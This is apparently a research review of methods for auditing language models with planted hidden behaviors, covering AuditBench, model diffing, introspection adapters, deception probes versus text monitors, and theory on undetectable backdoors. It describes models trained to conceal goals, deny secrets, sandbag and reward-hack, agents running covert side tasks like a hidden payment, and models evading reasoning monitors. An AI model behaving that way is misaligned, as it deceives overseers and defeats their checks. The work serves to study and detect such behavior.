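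The investigator sometimes failed to identify the hidden behavior even when it had relevant evidence. One model writes code that merely returns the expected answers to a programming task's tests. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model's growing enthusiasm during a conversation, which the investigator misread as sycophancy. Recognizing such clues is easy for a judge who knows the secret but harder for an investigator, who has to come up with the right explanation among many.

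### How much the lead of prompting means

One reader of Sheshadri and colleagues' forum post called the results a meaningful setback for using interpretability in audits. The researchers had trained the models to withstand prompts but not tools that examine their internals, which should have given those tools an advantage. Another reader agreed that current internal methods don't beat prompting but thought much better ones might exist.

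Only the prompting tools had scaffolding, which makes the comparison less even than it looks. Without scaffolding, they added nothing to plain chat, while the inside tools other than honesty steering scored 3 or 4 points above plain chat on average. The investigator could give the scaffolded tools a hint and get back responses to inputs chosen with it in mind. The autoencoder, logit lens and oracle always ran on the same 50 general questions, so the investigator couldn't direct them at something suspicious. They did get some help of another kind, because the researchers tuned their filters, along with the strength of the steering vectors, on 12 of the models, which also count toward the final results.

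A stronger investigator might make better use of noisy output, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. They also released versions of their models based on Qwen 3 14B, but the main results all come from Llama 3.3 70B, so the tools could rank differently on another model.

It is also unclear why KTO made the models harder for inside tools to read. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) trained "student" models on AuditBench models and found that the students confessed more than the originals, but much less so when the original had gone through KTO. KTO may teach a stronger habit of concealment, but the paper's preferred explanation is that KTO models have much less access to knowledge of their own behavior. A tool that looks for this knowledge while the model answers general questions would then have little to find.

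A small test in a forum post, *NLA Verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B*, found a similar drop with a different tool for reading model internals. One network described activations in words, and a second tried to reconstruct the activations from those descriptions. A classifier using the descriptions that produced the worst reconstructions identified the behavior in 40% of cases before any training against confession, 31% after imitation training and none after KTO. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only five runs per model.

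### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Document-trained models may be easier for inside tools partly because of how researchers make them. Minder and colleagues measured this effect in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran a fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and calculated the average difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens:

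$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\bigl(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x)\bigr)$$

They then translated $\bar{\delta}_j$ into words and used it to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and the steered model wrote about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

An agent based on GPT-5 used this evidence to identify the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 models, while asking the models only five questions. An agent using chat alone succeeded in 39%, even with 50 questions. Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If all the training examples are about cake, a model can predict them slightly better by keeping the idea of cake active all the time. Removing the trace made models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and, in two of three cases, better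 at predicting ordinary text.

When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent no longer identified the subject on average. Broad training, such as turning a model into a chatbot, left few or no traces. AuditBench's transcript-trained models, whose data was half ordinary conversation, may therefore be the more realistic test. Neither outside nor inside tools did well on them.

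However, *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that the logit lens tended to work better on test models that were more capable and wrote more naturally. In one case, retraining made a model more capable and raised the accuracy of the rule recovered with the lens from 0.56 to 0.76.

### Comparing a suspect with its original

None of AuditBench's 13 tool sets compares a suspect with the model it came from. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at ICML 2026, tried two ways of doing this on the same 56 models. One uses the weights. For each weight matrix, the examiner subtracts the original from the fine-tuned version and splits the difference into simple parts, ordered by size:

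$$\Delta W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

The examiner keeps only the first part, adds it to the original weights and talks to the resulting model. An earlier forum post, *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, reports that this can preserve the planted behavior while removing the effects of the training against confession.

A simple case shows how that can happen. Suppose that $\Delta W = 5\,u_1v_1^{\top} + 2\,u_2v_2^{\top}$, where the larger term produces the behavior, the smaller term produces the secrecy, and the two are perpendicular. Keeping only the larger term removes all the secrecy. AuditBench's models may be unusually close to this case because Sheshadri and colleagues trained the two sets of changes one after the other and added them together. The behavior and the secrecy might be harder to separate in a model that learned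 both at the same time.

The other method uses only output probabilities. It makes the suspect favor words that it finds more likely than a reference model does. In a common form of this idea, called contrastive decoding, the suspect chooses the next word $w$ with a probability proportional to

$$p_{\text{suspect}}(w)\left(\frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(w)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose both models give an ordinary word a probability of 0.6, while a revealing word has a probability of 0.02 in the suspect model and 0.0005 in the reference model. With $\alpha = 1$, the ordinary word keeps its weight of 0.6, but the revealing word's weight rises to $0.02 \times 40 = 0.8$, making it the more likely of the two.

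Truncating the weight difference substantially outperformed earlier methods on document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on transcript-trained ones. Contrastive decoding matched this performance without access to the weights. It also worked when a reference with a safety prompt replaced the original model.

Other work suggests that output probabilities can replace internals when an examiner has the model from both before and after fine-tuning. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) recovered text planted by narrow fine-tuning using only the two models' outputs. Its method did better than Minder and colleagues' activation differences and was about 170 times faster. It is still unclear which method of comparing the models' internals is best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that researchers had tested weight-based and activation-based methods on different models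 and with different metrics, so their published results can't be compared.

An examiner who sees only replies can also compare two models. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected replies from pairs of models to 1,000 real user prompts. In one method, a language model described the differences between replies and summarized the recurring ones. The other method ran the replies through a separate language model and used a sparse autoencoder to find features that one model's replies activated more often than the other's. Neither method used the internals of the models being compared.

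The two methods performed about equally well overall, although the language model described behavior in more general terms. Both detected that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, but missed that Cywiński's gender model assumes every user is a woman. Few of the prompts could have revealed this assumption, and the model never stated it in its replies. *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents* found that agents able to question two models beat single-model auditors when a change was subtle. On a model with a secret behavior, the agents found real differences from the original but not the one the researchers had intended.

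### Training a suspect to describe itself

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used fine-tuning as an auditing tool. They trained hundreds of models with known behaviors from the same original model. They then trained one small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that made each model describe its own behavior when asked. An examiner can add the adapter to a new suspect model fine-tuned from the same original and ask it what is unusual about its behavior.

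On AuditBench, the investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best inside tool. The adapter may no longer have a lead over prompting, because scaffolded text completion scores 58.0% in the current version of the benchmark. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models gave a correct description at least once. Those 50 must include at least 22 of the 28 KTO models, which is some evidence that KTO hadn't erased all information about the behavior.

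The adapter also produces false reports, often of behaviors from its own training. Shenoy and colleagues tried a version of it on the two sandbagging models from the UK AI Security Institute's game. Reports of some form of sandbagging appeared in 33.0% of these models' responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that weren't sandbagging. One such report therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging, and the reports did not correctly describe how the two models actually sandbagged.

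*WaXup* (2026) improved these adapters on the Qwen versions of AuditBench. The largest gain was on the hardest group, the transcript-trained models with KTO, where the score rose by 7.3 percentage points, a 44% relative increase, which implies a final score of only about 24%.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, instead measured how readily a model learns a behavior that it may already have. The examiner fine-tunes the suspect on open examples of the behavior but updates only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable weights. If $e(p)$ is the strength of the behavior afterwards, the measure is

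$$R(p) = \frac{e(p)}{e(1)}$$

An $R$ near 1 means that changing a few weights had almost as much effect as changing all of them, which suggests that the behavior was already present. When Kane and colleagues updated 5% of the weights of Qwen3.6-35B, $R$ was 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code, which other researchers had found through a large search of prompts. $R$ was zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, which the same search had not found.

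The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen 3 14B, most clearly with 10% to 20% of the weights. All seven were transcript-trained models with KTO, the group on which almost every other tool had failed. The training examples didn't have to match the secret exactly. For the model that opposes AI regulation, they contained dismissals of a company's internal safety checks and calls for the company to release its models quickly.

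This result is promising, but the test was easier than an audit. Kane and colleagues chose models that showed their behavior clearly before the test, and the examiner has to suspect roughly the right behavior to write the examples. In the AuditBench comparison, the only control was the original model, which had none of the tested models' fine-tuning. Another AuditBench model with a different hidden behavior would have been a better control. Kane and colleagues made this kind of comparison with five smaller models of their own, and four of them learned their own hidden behavior most readily. They haven't measured how often the method misses a behavior or raises a false alarm.

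## Lie-detecting probes against monitors that read text

Most of the models in these audits denied their secrets when an auditor asked. If a detector could tell false denials from true ones, an auditor could learn something from a denial. The two main kinds of detector researchers have built are probes on the model's activations and monitors, usually other language models, that read its text.

### Probes trained on role play

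In *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a probe on simple facts. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), each training pair has the model make the same statement under two instructions, "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and one that asks it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. It never receives the last five tokens of a statement, so it may get "The blue whale is the" but not the "largest" or "smallest" that follows. This keeps it from simply learning to recognize false statements. The UK AI Security Institute's blue team trained its probes in much the same way.

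The test cases were much richer than the training data, with models that concealed insider trading, deliberately did badly on safety tests or played deceptive characters. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the probe's AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. It also notes that the probe responds to text that is merely about deception, and that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues themselves said the deception was visible in what the models wrote. A monitor that reads text could therefore have caught it too, so the high scores don't show what a probe adds to a text monitor. Parrack and colleagues proposed measuring this directly by how much a text monitor improves when it also gets the probe's scores.

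Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while falsely flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging the scores of its tokens, but the code set the alarm threshold using individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary replies. With the threshold set on whole replies, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies in the role-playing test instead of 96%. This drop means the corrected threshold must be stricter, so the original must have falsely flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies.

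### Lies that one probe misses

Natarajan and colleagues tested the same kind of probe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, with ten sets of deceptive and honest replies. Its AUROC averaged 0.689, but was 0.984 when the model had instructions to lie in a game and only 0.374 when the model was under pressure to contradict facts it knew. In one of these pressure cases, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and had to say whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe responds to departures from what the role requires, and that it flagged the truthful answer because this role required a lie.

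They then trained 2,000 probes to see which choices matter. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. They conclude that these probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they look, because a factor explains more variance when it is varied more widely. They tried dozens of instructions but only three layers, and every set of facts was simple.

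Some of the instructions targeted a particular kind of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or lying under pressure. The best single probe raised the average AUROC by 0.032, to 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe for each test set raised it by 0.108, to 0.797. That choice used the test results, which inflates the second figure, but chance doesn't explain all of the gain. The probe that scored best on half of a test set also ranked first of 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance.

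Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found that probes failed worse when trained on some kinds of lie and tested on others. They trained probes on a benchmark's standard examples plus 1,000 examples that contrasted outright fabrications with truthful replies, then tested them on four other kinds of lie told by a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. For comparison, they trained other probes on half of each test set and tested them on the other half.

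| What the model lies about | AUROC, trained on other lies | AUROC, trained on the same lies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is human or an AI | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Answers to multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe usually gave the honest reply the higher score for lying. The last column shows that the activations separate lies from honest replies within each test, though a probe trained and tested on one narrow set can also exploit shortcuts such as subject matter. More complex probes and sparse-autoencoder features did not consistently improve the results. In a separate comparison, Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on omissions, on exaggerations, and on a mixture of these with fabrications. The mixture was not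 the best training set for any test. They did not run significance tests, and 1,000 examples is a small training set.

### Training on 163,016 transcripts

FAR.AI, the research group that helped with the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, tried far more data. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid the question of intent by looking only for knowing falsehoods. A reply $r$ in the context $C$ contains a knowing falsehood for the model $M$ if

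$$\text{for some statement } s \text{ in } r,\quad \mathrm{Bel}_M(\lnot s \mid C)$$

where $\mathrm{Bel}_M(\lnot s \mid C)$ means that the model believes $s$ to be false, given everything before the reply. This leaves out misleading statements that are true. It includes a true statement that the model wrongly believes to be false.

A falsehood is contextual if the transcript establishes the truth, for instance because a software tool has just reported it, so a careful reader can spot the falsehood. Otherwise it is introspective, and labeling it requires knowledge of the model. Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect because the same label holds for any competent model, so the training set, FIBS, consists of them.

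FIBS has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of the transcripts contain a falsehood. About three quarters come from existing datasets with a follow-up question added, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The first reply and the answer to the follow-up can each be true or false, which gives four combinations. A "yes" is a lie only if the first reply was false, so a probe can't succeed by recognizing the word. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, taking another language model's judgment as correct.

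They trained four kinds of probe, each of which reads six layers. The sizes below are for Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 397 billion parameters.

| Probe | Tokens it reads | How it combines the activations | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | The last one | Averages six linear probes, one per layer | 24,582 |
| MLPEnsemble | The last one | Averages six small neural networks | 6.3 million |
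| EFC | The final question and answer | Uses their average and how they vary together across tokens | 3.2 million |
| Axial | The final question and answer | Uses attention across tokens, then across layers | 7.3 million |

To score a transcript $x$, the researchers usually add a follow-up question and run the probe $f$ twice, once with each answer written in:

$$c(x) = f(x, \text{lying answer}) - f(x, \text{truthful answer})$$

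The subtraction removes anything that raises both scores equally. For example, an innocent conversation about fraud might score 0.60 with one answer and 0.58 with the other, a difference of only 0.02. A lie might score 0.90 and 0.35, a difference of 0.55.

### Probes and text monitors on AI agents

Hollinsworth and colleagues first tested the probes on agents that use software tools. In some runs, the agent's instructions included a hidden side task. In one, the user asked for help repaying friends after a trip to Cabo, and the agent also scheduled a payment of 5,000 to another account and labeled it as resort fees. After every step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and computed the probe's score. A detector had to distinguish steps at or after the start of the side task from earlier steps and from steps in honest runs.

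On the first set of tasks, SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor. On the second, BashArena, the best probe had 98.0% and the best monitor 97.6%. Both gaps are small, and the BashArena gap depends on the researchers having asked specifically about "a hidden side task". With the more general question, every probe on that agent scored 3 to 6 percentage points lower, which would have put them all behind the monitor.

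The probes' advantage is clearer at a strict threshold. When 1% of innocent steps were falsely flagged, the EFC probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 73% of the guilty steps on SHADE-Arena, while Qwen caught 30% by monitoring the text of its own runs. In both sets of tasks, the probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the guilty steps than Kimi K3, another large model used as a monitor. The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset. Running a probe costs a small fraction of what running a large monitor does.

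Whether probes or text monitors catch more depends on the agent and the threshold. With false alarms limited to 1%, the monitor GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of guilty SHADE-Arena steps when Kimi K3 was the agent, and the best probe caught 64.5%. With a 5% limit, Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 88.9% of the guilty steps of another agent, Nemotron-3 Ultra, and the best probe caught 78.9%. Some commercial monitors refused to process many steps. Claude Opus 5.5 refused about half of Qwen's guilty steps and 5% of its innocent ones. The researchers counted each refusal as maximum suspicion, so no threshold could keep Opus's false alarms down to 1%. This result is weak evidence of how well Opus would judge the steps if it answered.

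Even 1% is a lot for an agent that takes many steps. Qwen's SHADE-Arena runs averaged 31 steps. If false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one in an honest run of that length would be

$$1 - 0.99^{31} \approx 27\%$$

The monitors were also at a disadvantage because they saw the agent's actions and visible messages, but not its reasoning or the system prompt that contained the side task. The probes read the agent's activations, which probably reflected that prompt. But a probe that detected only the prompt would have done badly, because the steps before the side task began counted as innocent.

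### Monitors that read the reasoning

Hollinsworth and colleagues left out monitors that read an agent's reasoning, which they call the most powerful kind of text monitor, because they expect reasoning to become less revealing. Developers have accidentally trained models in ways that put pressure on their written reasoning, and models can do more and more without writing any. The omission makes sense as preparation for future models, but these results don't show that probes beat the best text monitors available now.

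Cooney and colleagues did include a monitor that reads reasoning. Their judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, saw the whole conversation except the system prompt. They tested it and three other detectors on 31 models instructed to lie about trivia, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged. The judge scored 0.98 on both Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, while Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe scored 0.84 on Kimi K2.6 and 0.91 on GLM-5.1. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

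They then fine-tuned 13 models to have a secret and deny it. Some of the secrets, such as knowing the user's gender, came from earlier audits. The "did you lie?" probe in the table below reads the model's activations at its answer when it is asked whether it lied. The unrelated-questions detector looks for a pattern in the model's output probabilities on 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie.

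| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, well ahead of the others. But Cooney and colleagues had removed conversations where the model's reasoning didn't clearly show the secret, which left lies that such a judge could catch. Models also don't always reveal a plan in their reasoning. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites a study in which models evaded such monitors in 16% to 36% of successful sandbagging attempts.

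Poor thresholds explain part of the probes' failure. A detector that catches 5% of lies and flags 1% of honest replies has a balanced accuracy of $(0.05 + 0.99)/2 = 0.52$, even if it ranks lies above honest replies fairly well. Both probes had an AUROC of 0.75, which suggests that they retained some information about the trained lies, but not enough to judge a single denial confidently.

### The same denial from two models

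Hollinsworth and colleagues reused seven of these secrets and added one of their own. In their most telling test, they asked two models whether they had a particular hidden goal, and both said no. One was lying, because it had learned that goal in training, while the other had a different goal and was telling the truth. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but the axial probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%.

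No monitor could do this from the denial alone. A monitor's score $m$ depends only on the text $t$, while a probe's input also depends on the weights of the model that produced it:

$$t_A = t_B \;\Rightarrow\; m(t_A) = m(t_B), \qquad \text{but in general } h_A(t) \neq h_B(t)$$

If the two texts are identical, a monitor must give them the same score, however capable it is, and its AUROC is 0.5.

The two models differ in more than their honesty, and probes can mistake harmless fine-tuning for sandbagging. This is less of a concern here because the probe was trained on FIBS, which did not label either model as the liar. A second test removes the difference between models by comparing each model's denials about its own goal with its denials about goals it didn't have. The AUROC was 90.4% to 99.7% for five of the eight models, 81% and 83% for the two gender models, and 63% for a model that sandbags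 on math. The probe might be responding to a familiar subject in the question in this second test, but that can't explain the first test's result, because both models answered the same question.

An outside auditor can keep testing a model after the denial. One of the models invents citations when it answers questions about AI safety, so an auditor could ask it several such questions and look up the references. Another steers customers toward renting computers from a fictional company called Bird Labs, and an auditor would see this in its advice. Two models with different hidden goals must behave differently on some inputs, but the difficulty is finding those inputs, as with the secret loyalty to a politician.

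Output probabilities can also distinguish the two denials. After each one, the researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and computed

$$r(x) = \log p(\text{No} \mid x) - \log p(\text{Yes} \mid x)$$

A model that has just lied may still answer "yes", but give "no" a higher probability than it would after an honest reply. A score based on these two probabilities had a median AUROC of 91.3% across the eight models, slightly above the axial probe's 90.8%. Computing the score doesn't require access to activations. The test therefore shows a limit of reading text, but it doesn't show that an examiner needs the model's activations to detect lies.

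These results are much better than Cooney and colleagues' AUROC of 0.75 for closely related models. The larger dataset and more complex probes are one possible reason. But the probability score did equally well without either, so asking a follow-up question and comparing the two possible answers may account for much of the improvement.

An auditor could also easily miss the Bird Labs model's goal, because the model has it only when its system prompt says that the user is a business customer. In that setting, the probe caught 94% of false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. When the prompt said that the user was on the free plan, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-plan persona may not believe it has the goal. An auditor who tested only the free plan would find nothing, much like one who tests a backdoored model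 without the trigger.

### How anyone knows what a model believes

We can trust a lie detector only as much as the labels used to test it, and calling a model's statement a lie makes a claim about what the model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can label with confidence. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice might want to mislead her, but it could just as well have learned to give wrong answers whenever it sees the name. They compare this with a dog that whines at the door to be let out and then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door, with no idea of what its owner thinks. One test is whether the dog changes its behavior when the owner is skeptical, and Smith and colleagues recommend similar experiments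 with models.

Role play creates another ambiguity, since a model told to play a liar may only be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a reply that contradicts its earlier answers may be sincere. This second problem affects one test in *Telling FIBS*. The researchers kept questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, gave it a hint toward another answer, and counted the new answer as a lie. But the model might have trusted the hint. The probe's follow-up question was whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint. A "yes" would be false even if the model had sincerely changed its mind, so high scores on this test don't establish that the hinted answer was a lie.

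Some labels are simply wrong. One benchmark puts models under pressure over hazardous knowledge and counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model said in harmless settings. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check Llama 3.3 70B's answers, it disputed 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels. About a third of the underlying questions may have faulty answer keys. Moustafa and colleagues got their AUROC of 0.31 on the same benchmark with a different model, so bad labels may explain some of that failure.

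Cooney and colleagues looked for evidence of belief by testing their gender models on a task outside the training data: translating sentences into French, where "I went" is spelled differently for a man and a woman. The better of their two base models used the gender it had learned in 78% of such cases. The female version of Cywiński's gender model assumed a man 23% of the time, which makes it less certain that its denials were lies.

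Asking a model about itself is not a reliable check either. The original Llama 3.3 70B, which was not trained in any of AuditBench's hidden behaviors, falsely admitted to four of them on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. AuditBench's main results all come from Llama, so some of the confessions in those results might have occurred without the planted behavior.

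Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies that some method already catches. These may be easier than the lies that matter most. Another risk is that researchers explain a detector's misses by deciding afterward that the model wasn't lying. When their probe's AUROC was only 63% on the model that sandbags on math, Hollinsworth and colleagues concluded that the model may not believe it has the goal when someone merely asks about it. The AUROC rose to 93% when the conversation already contained an example of the sandbagging, which gives their explanation some support. But they looked for this explanation only after the probe had failed, and Cooney and colleagues had found that the same kind of model reasoned about sandbagging on 94% of new math questions.

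## Can either approach hold against a model built to defeat it?

AuditBench and the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game both included models trained to withstand outside methods, but none trained to withstand tools that read activations. A real attacker could prepare for both. Theorists have studied how far detection is possible against an attacker who can change a model in any way, and their results apply to both kinds of method.

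### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, treat detection as a game about functions that output 0 or 1. All the functions come from some class $\mathcal{F}$, such as decision trees of a limited size. The attacker first chooses an ordinary function $f$ from the class and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs. Chance then picks a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$. Once the attacker knows the trigger, they choose a backdoored function $f^*$, also from $\mathcal{F}$, such that

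$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl(f^*(x) \neq f(x)\bigr) \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{but} \qquad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*)$$

The backdoored function $f^*$ is wrong on the trigger and differs from the original $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. A coin flip then determines whether the defender receives $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with its trigger. She has the function's full description and can run it on other inputs, and she must say which pair she received. The function class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some strategy gives the right answer with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker, including those who know the strategy.

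The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, nothing would distinguish the original function from the backdoored one, since either could be described as the other with a few outputs changed.

This defender has an easier job than someone who audits a model before release, because she already has the suspicious input. The setting was chosen because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be found efficiently from the model alone.

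If computing time is unlimited, the outcome depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure is the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign 0s and 1s in every possible combination. The best confidence a defender can achieve is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Her strategy is to predict the output on the suspicious input from the function's outputs on about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs. Most samples of that size miss every point the attacker changed. She repeats the prediction with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the function's actual output.

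With $d = 100$ and a backdoor that changes the output on one input in a million ($\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$), each prediction uses about 200,000 inputs. Given enough votes, the proof then limits the defender's chance of losing to about $15d\varepsilon = 0.15\%$. If the backdoor changes the output on one input in a thousand, the limit is 150%, so the proof guarantees nothing. Rare backdoors are easier to catch in this game because a small $\varepsilon$ leaves the attacker fewer functions to choose from.

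The guarantee is of little use for large networks, which can fit a very wide range of functions. For a class with a VC dimension of one billion, the limit stays below 10% only if the backdoor changes fewer than about one input in 150 billion. The strategy also takes exponential time. Haselhorst and colleagues' imitation model, which learns from the suspect model's behavior on ordinary prompts, uses a similar idea without the guarantee.

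### A defense that reads the mechanism

A practical defender needs a strategy that runs in a reasonable time. Christiano and colleagues show that such a strategy exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, because the defender can use that algorithm to make her predictions. But some classes, such as decision trees, can be defended without learning them.

A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. A random string of bits reaches a particular leaf $k$ steps down with probability $2^{-k}$. Suppose that the trigger reaches a leaf at depth $k$ in the original tree and at depth $k^*$ in the backdoored one. Every other input that reaches both leaves also gets the wrong output, and such inputs make up at least $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of the total. To stay within the limit, the attacker therefore needs

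$$k + k^* \ge \log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon = 2^{-60}$, the two depths, $k$ and $k^*$, must add up to at least 60. A tree with 1,000 leaves sends at most $1{,}000 \times 2^{-20}$, or about 0.1%, of random inputs to leaves at depth 20 or more. The trigger is random, so $k$ is almost certainly below 20 and $k^*$ above 40, and the defender only has to check the leaf's depth.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because it uses how the function computes its output. It evaluates the tree once, while the voting strategy needs many evaluations. They know of few other mechanistic defenses. They also show that a simple check of each gate in a Boolean formula can miss a backdoor.

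### The limit for general programs

Christiano and colleagues showed that no efficient detection strategy can do noticeably better than a coin flip on Boolean circuits of polynomial size, even with access to the whole circuit and the suspicious input. This class includes almost any practical computation on inputs of fixed length.

The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This kind of obfuscation efficiently scrambles programs so that, if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which one a scrambled version came from.

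In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which theorists had based many claims that problems are hard. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. It held that every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time, apart from a polynomial factor, as

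$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

This is a small improvement. With logarithms to base 2 and no hidden constant, the factor that multiplies $n$ is still 0.97 at a million variables.

The proof about circuits still holds because it relies on different, weaker assumptions. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, built obfuscation from the hardness of four problems. Each must resist attacks that take $2^{\lambda^c}$ steps for some $c > 0$, where $\lambda$ measures the size of the problem. The exponent in the new algorithm eventually exceeds $n^c$ for every $c$ below 1, so a similar speedup against one of the four problems would not refute the assumption.

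*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many other hardness results also hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990. That hypothesis is about the hardest instances of a problem, but cryptography needs randomly generated instances to be hard, so the hypothesis can't by itself establish that obfuscation is possible.

Recent work on lattices is a more direct concern. One of the four assumptions concerns learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations whose answers contain small random mistakes. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a quantum attack on some versions with extra algebraic structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on mainstream lattice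 systems, and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. Jain and colleagues use the unstructured problem. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation ChatGPT wrote at Smart's prompting, extends the 3-SAT method to structured versions but offers no practical attack.

A large quantum computer would break another of the four assumptions, using an algorithm from the 1990s, so the obfuscation result applies only to ordinary computers. If an assumption failed, the proof would fail too, but defenders would still have no detector.

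### Why the proofs don't settle what training produces

A worst-case theorem rules out an efficient detector that works on every circuit, but one might still exist for the networks people actually train. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the circuits in their proof, though they find it plausible that a trained network could be hard to read in a looser sense. A developer also has the training data and a record of how the model changed, while the defender in the game gets only the finished function. Information about how the attacker built that function would make the defender's task easy.

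The theory's positive results are just as hard to transfer, because the game forces the attacker to accept a random trigger, and a model that learned to behave well only during training would not face that restriction. Christiano and colleagues are also wary of defenses based on learning in that case, because a similar learning process produced the deception. They are more hopeful about a method that finds the mechanism by which a model detects that it is in training.

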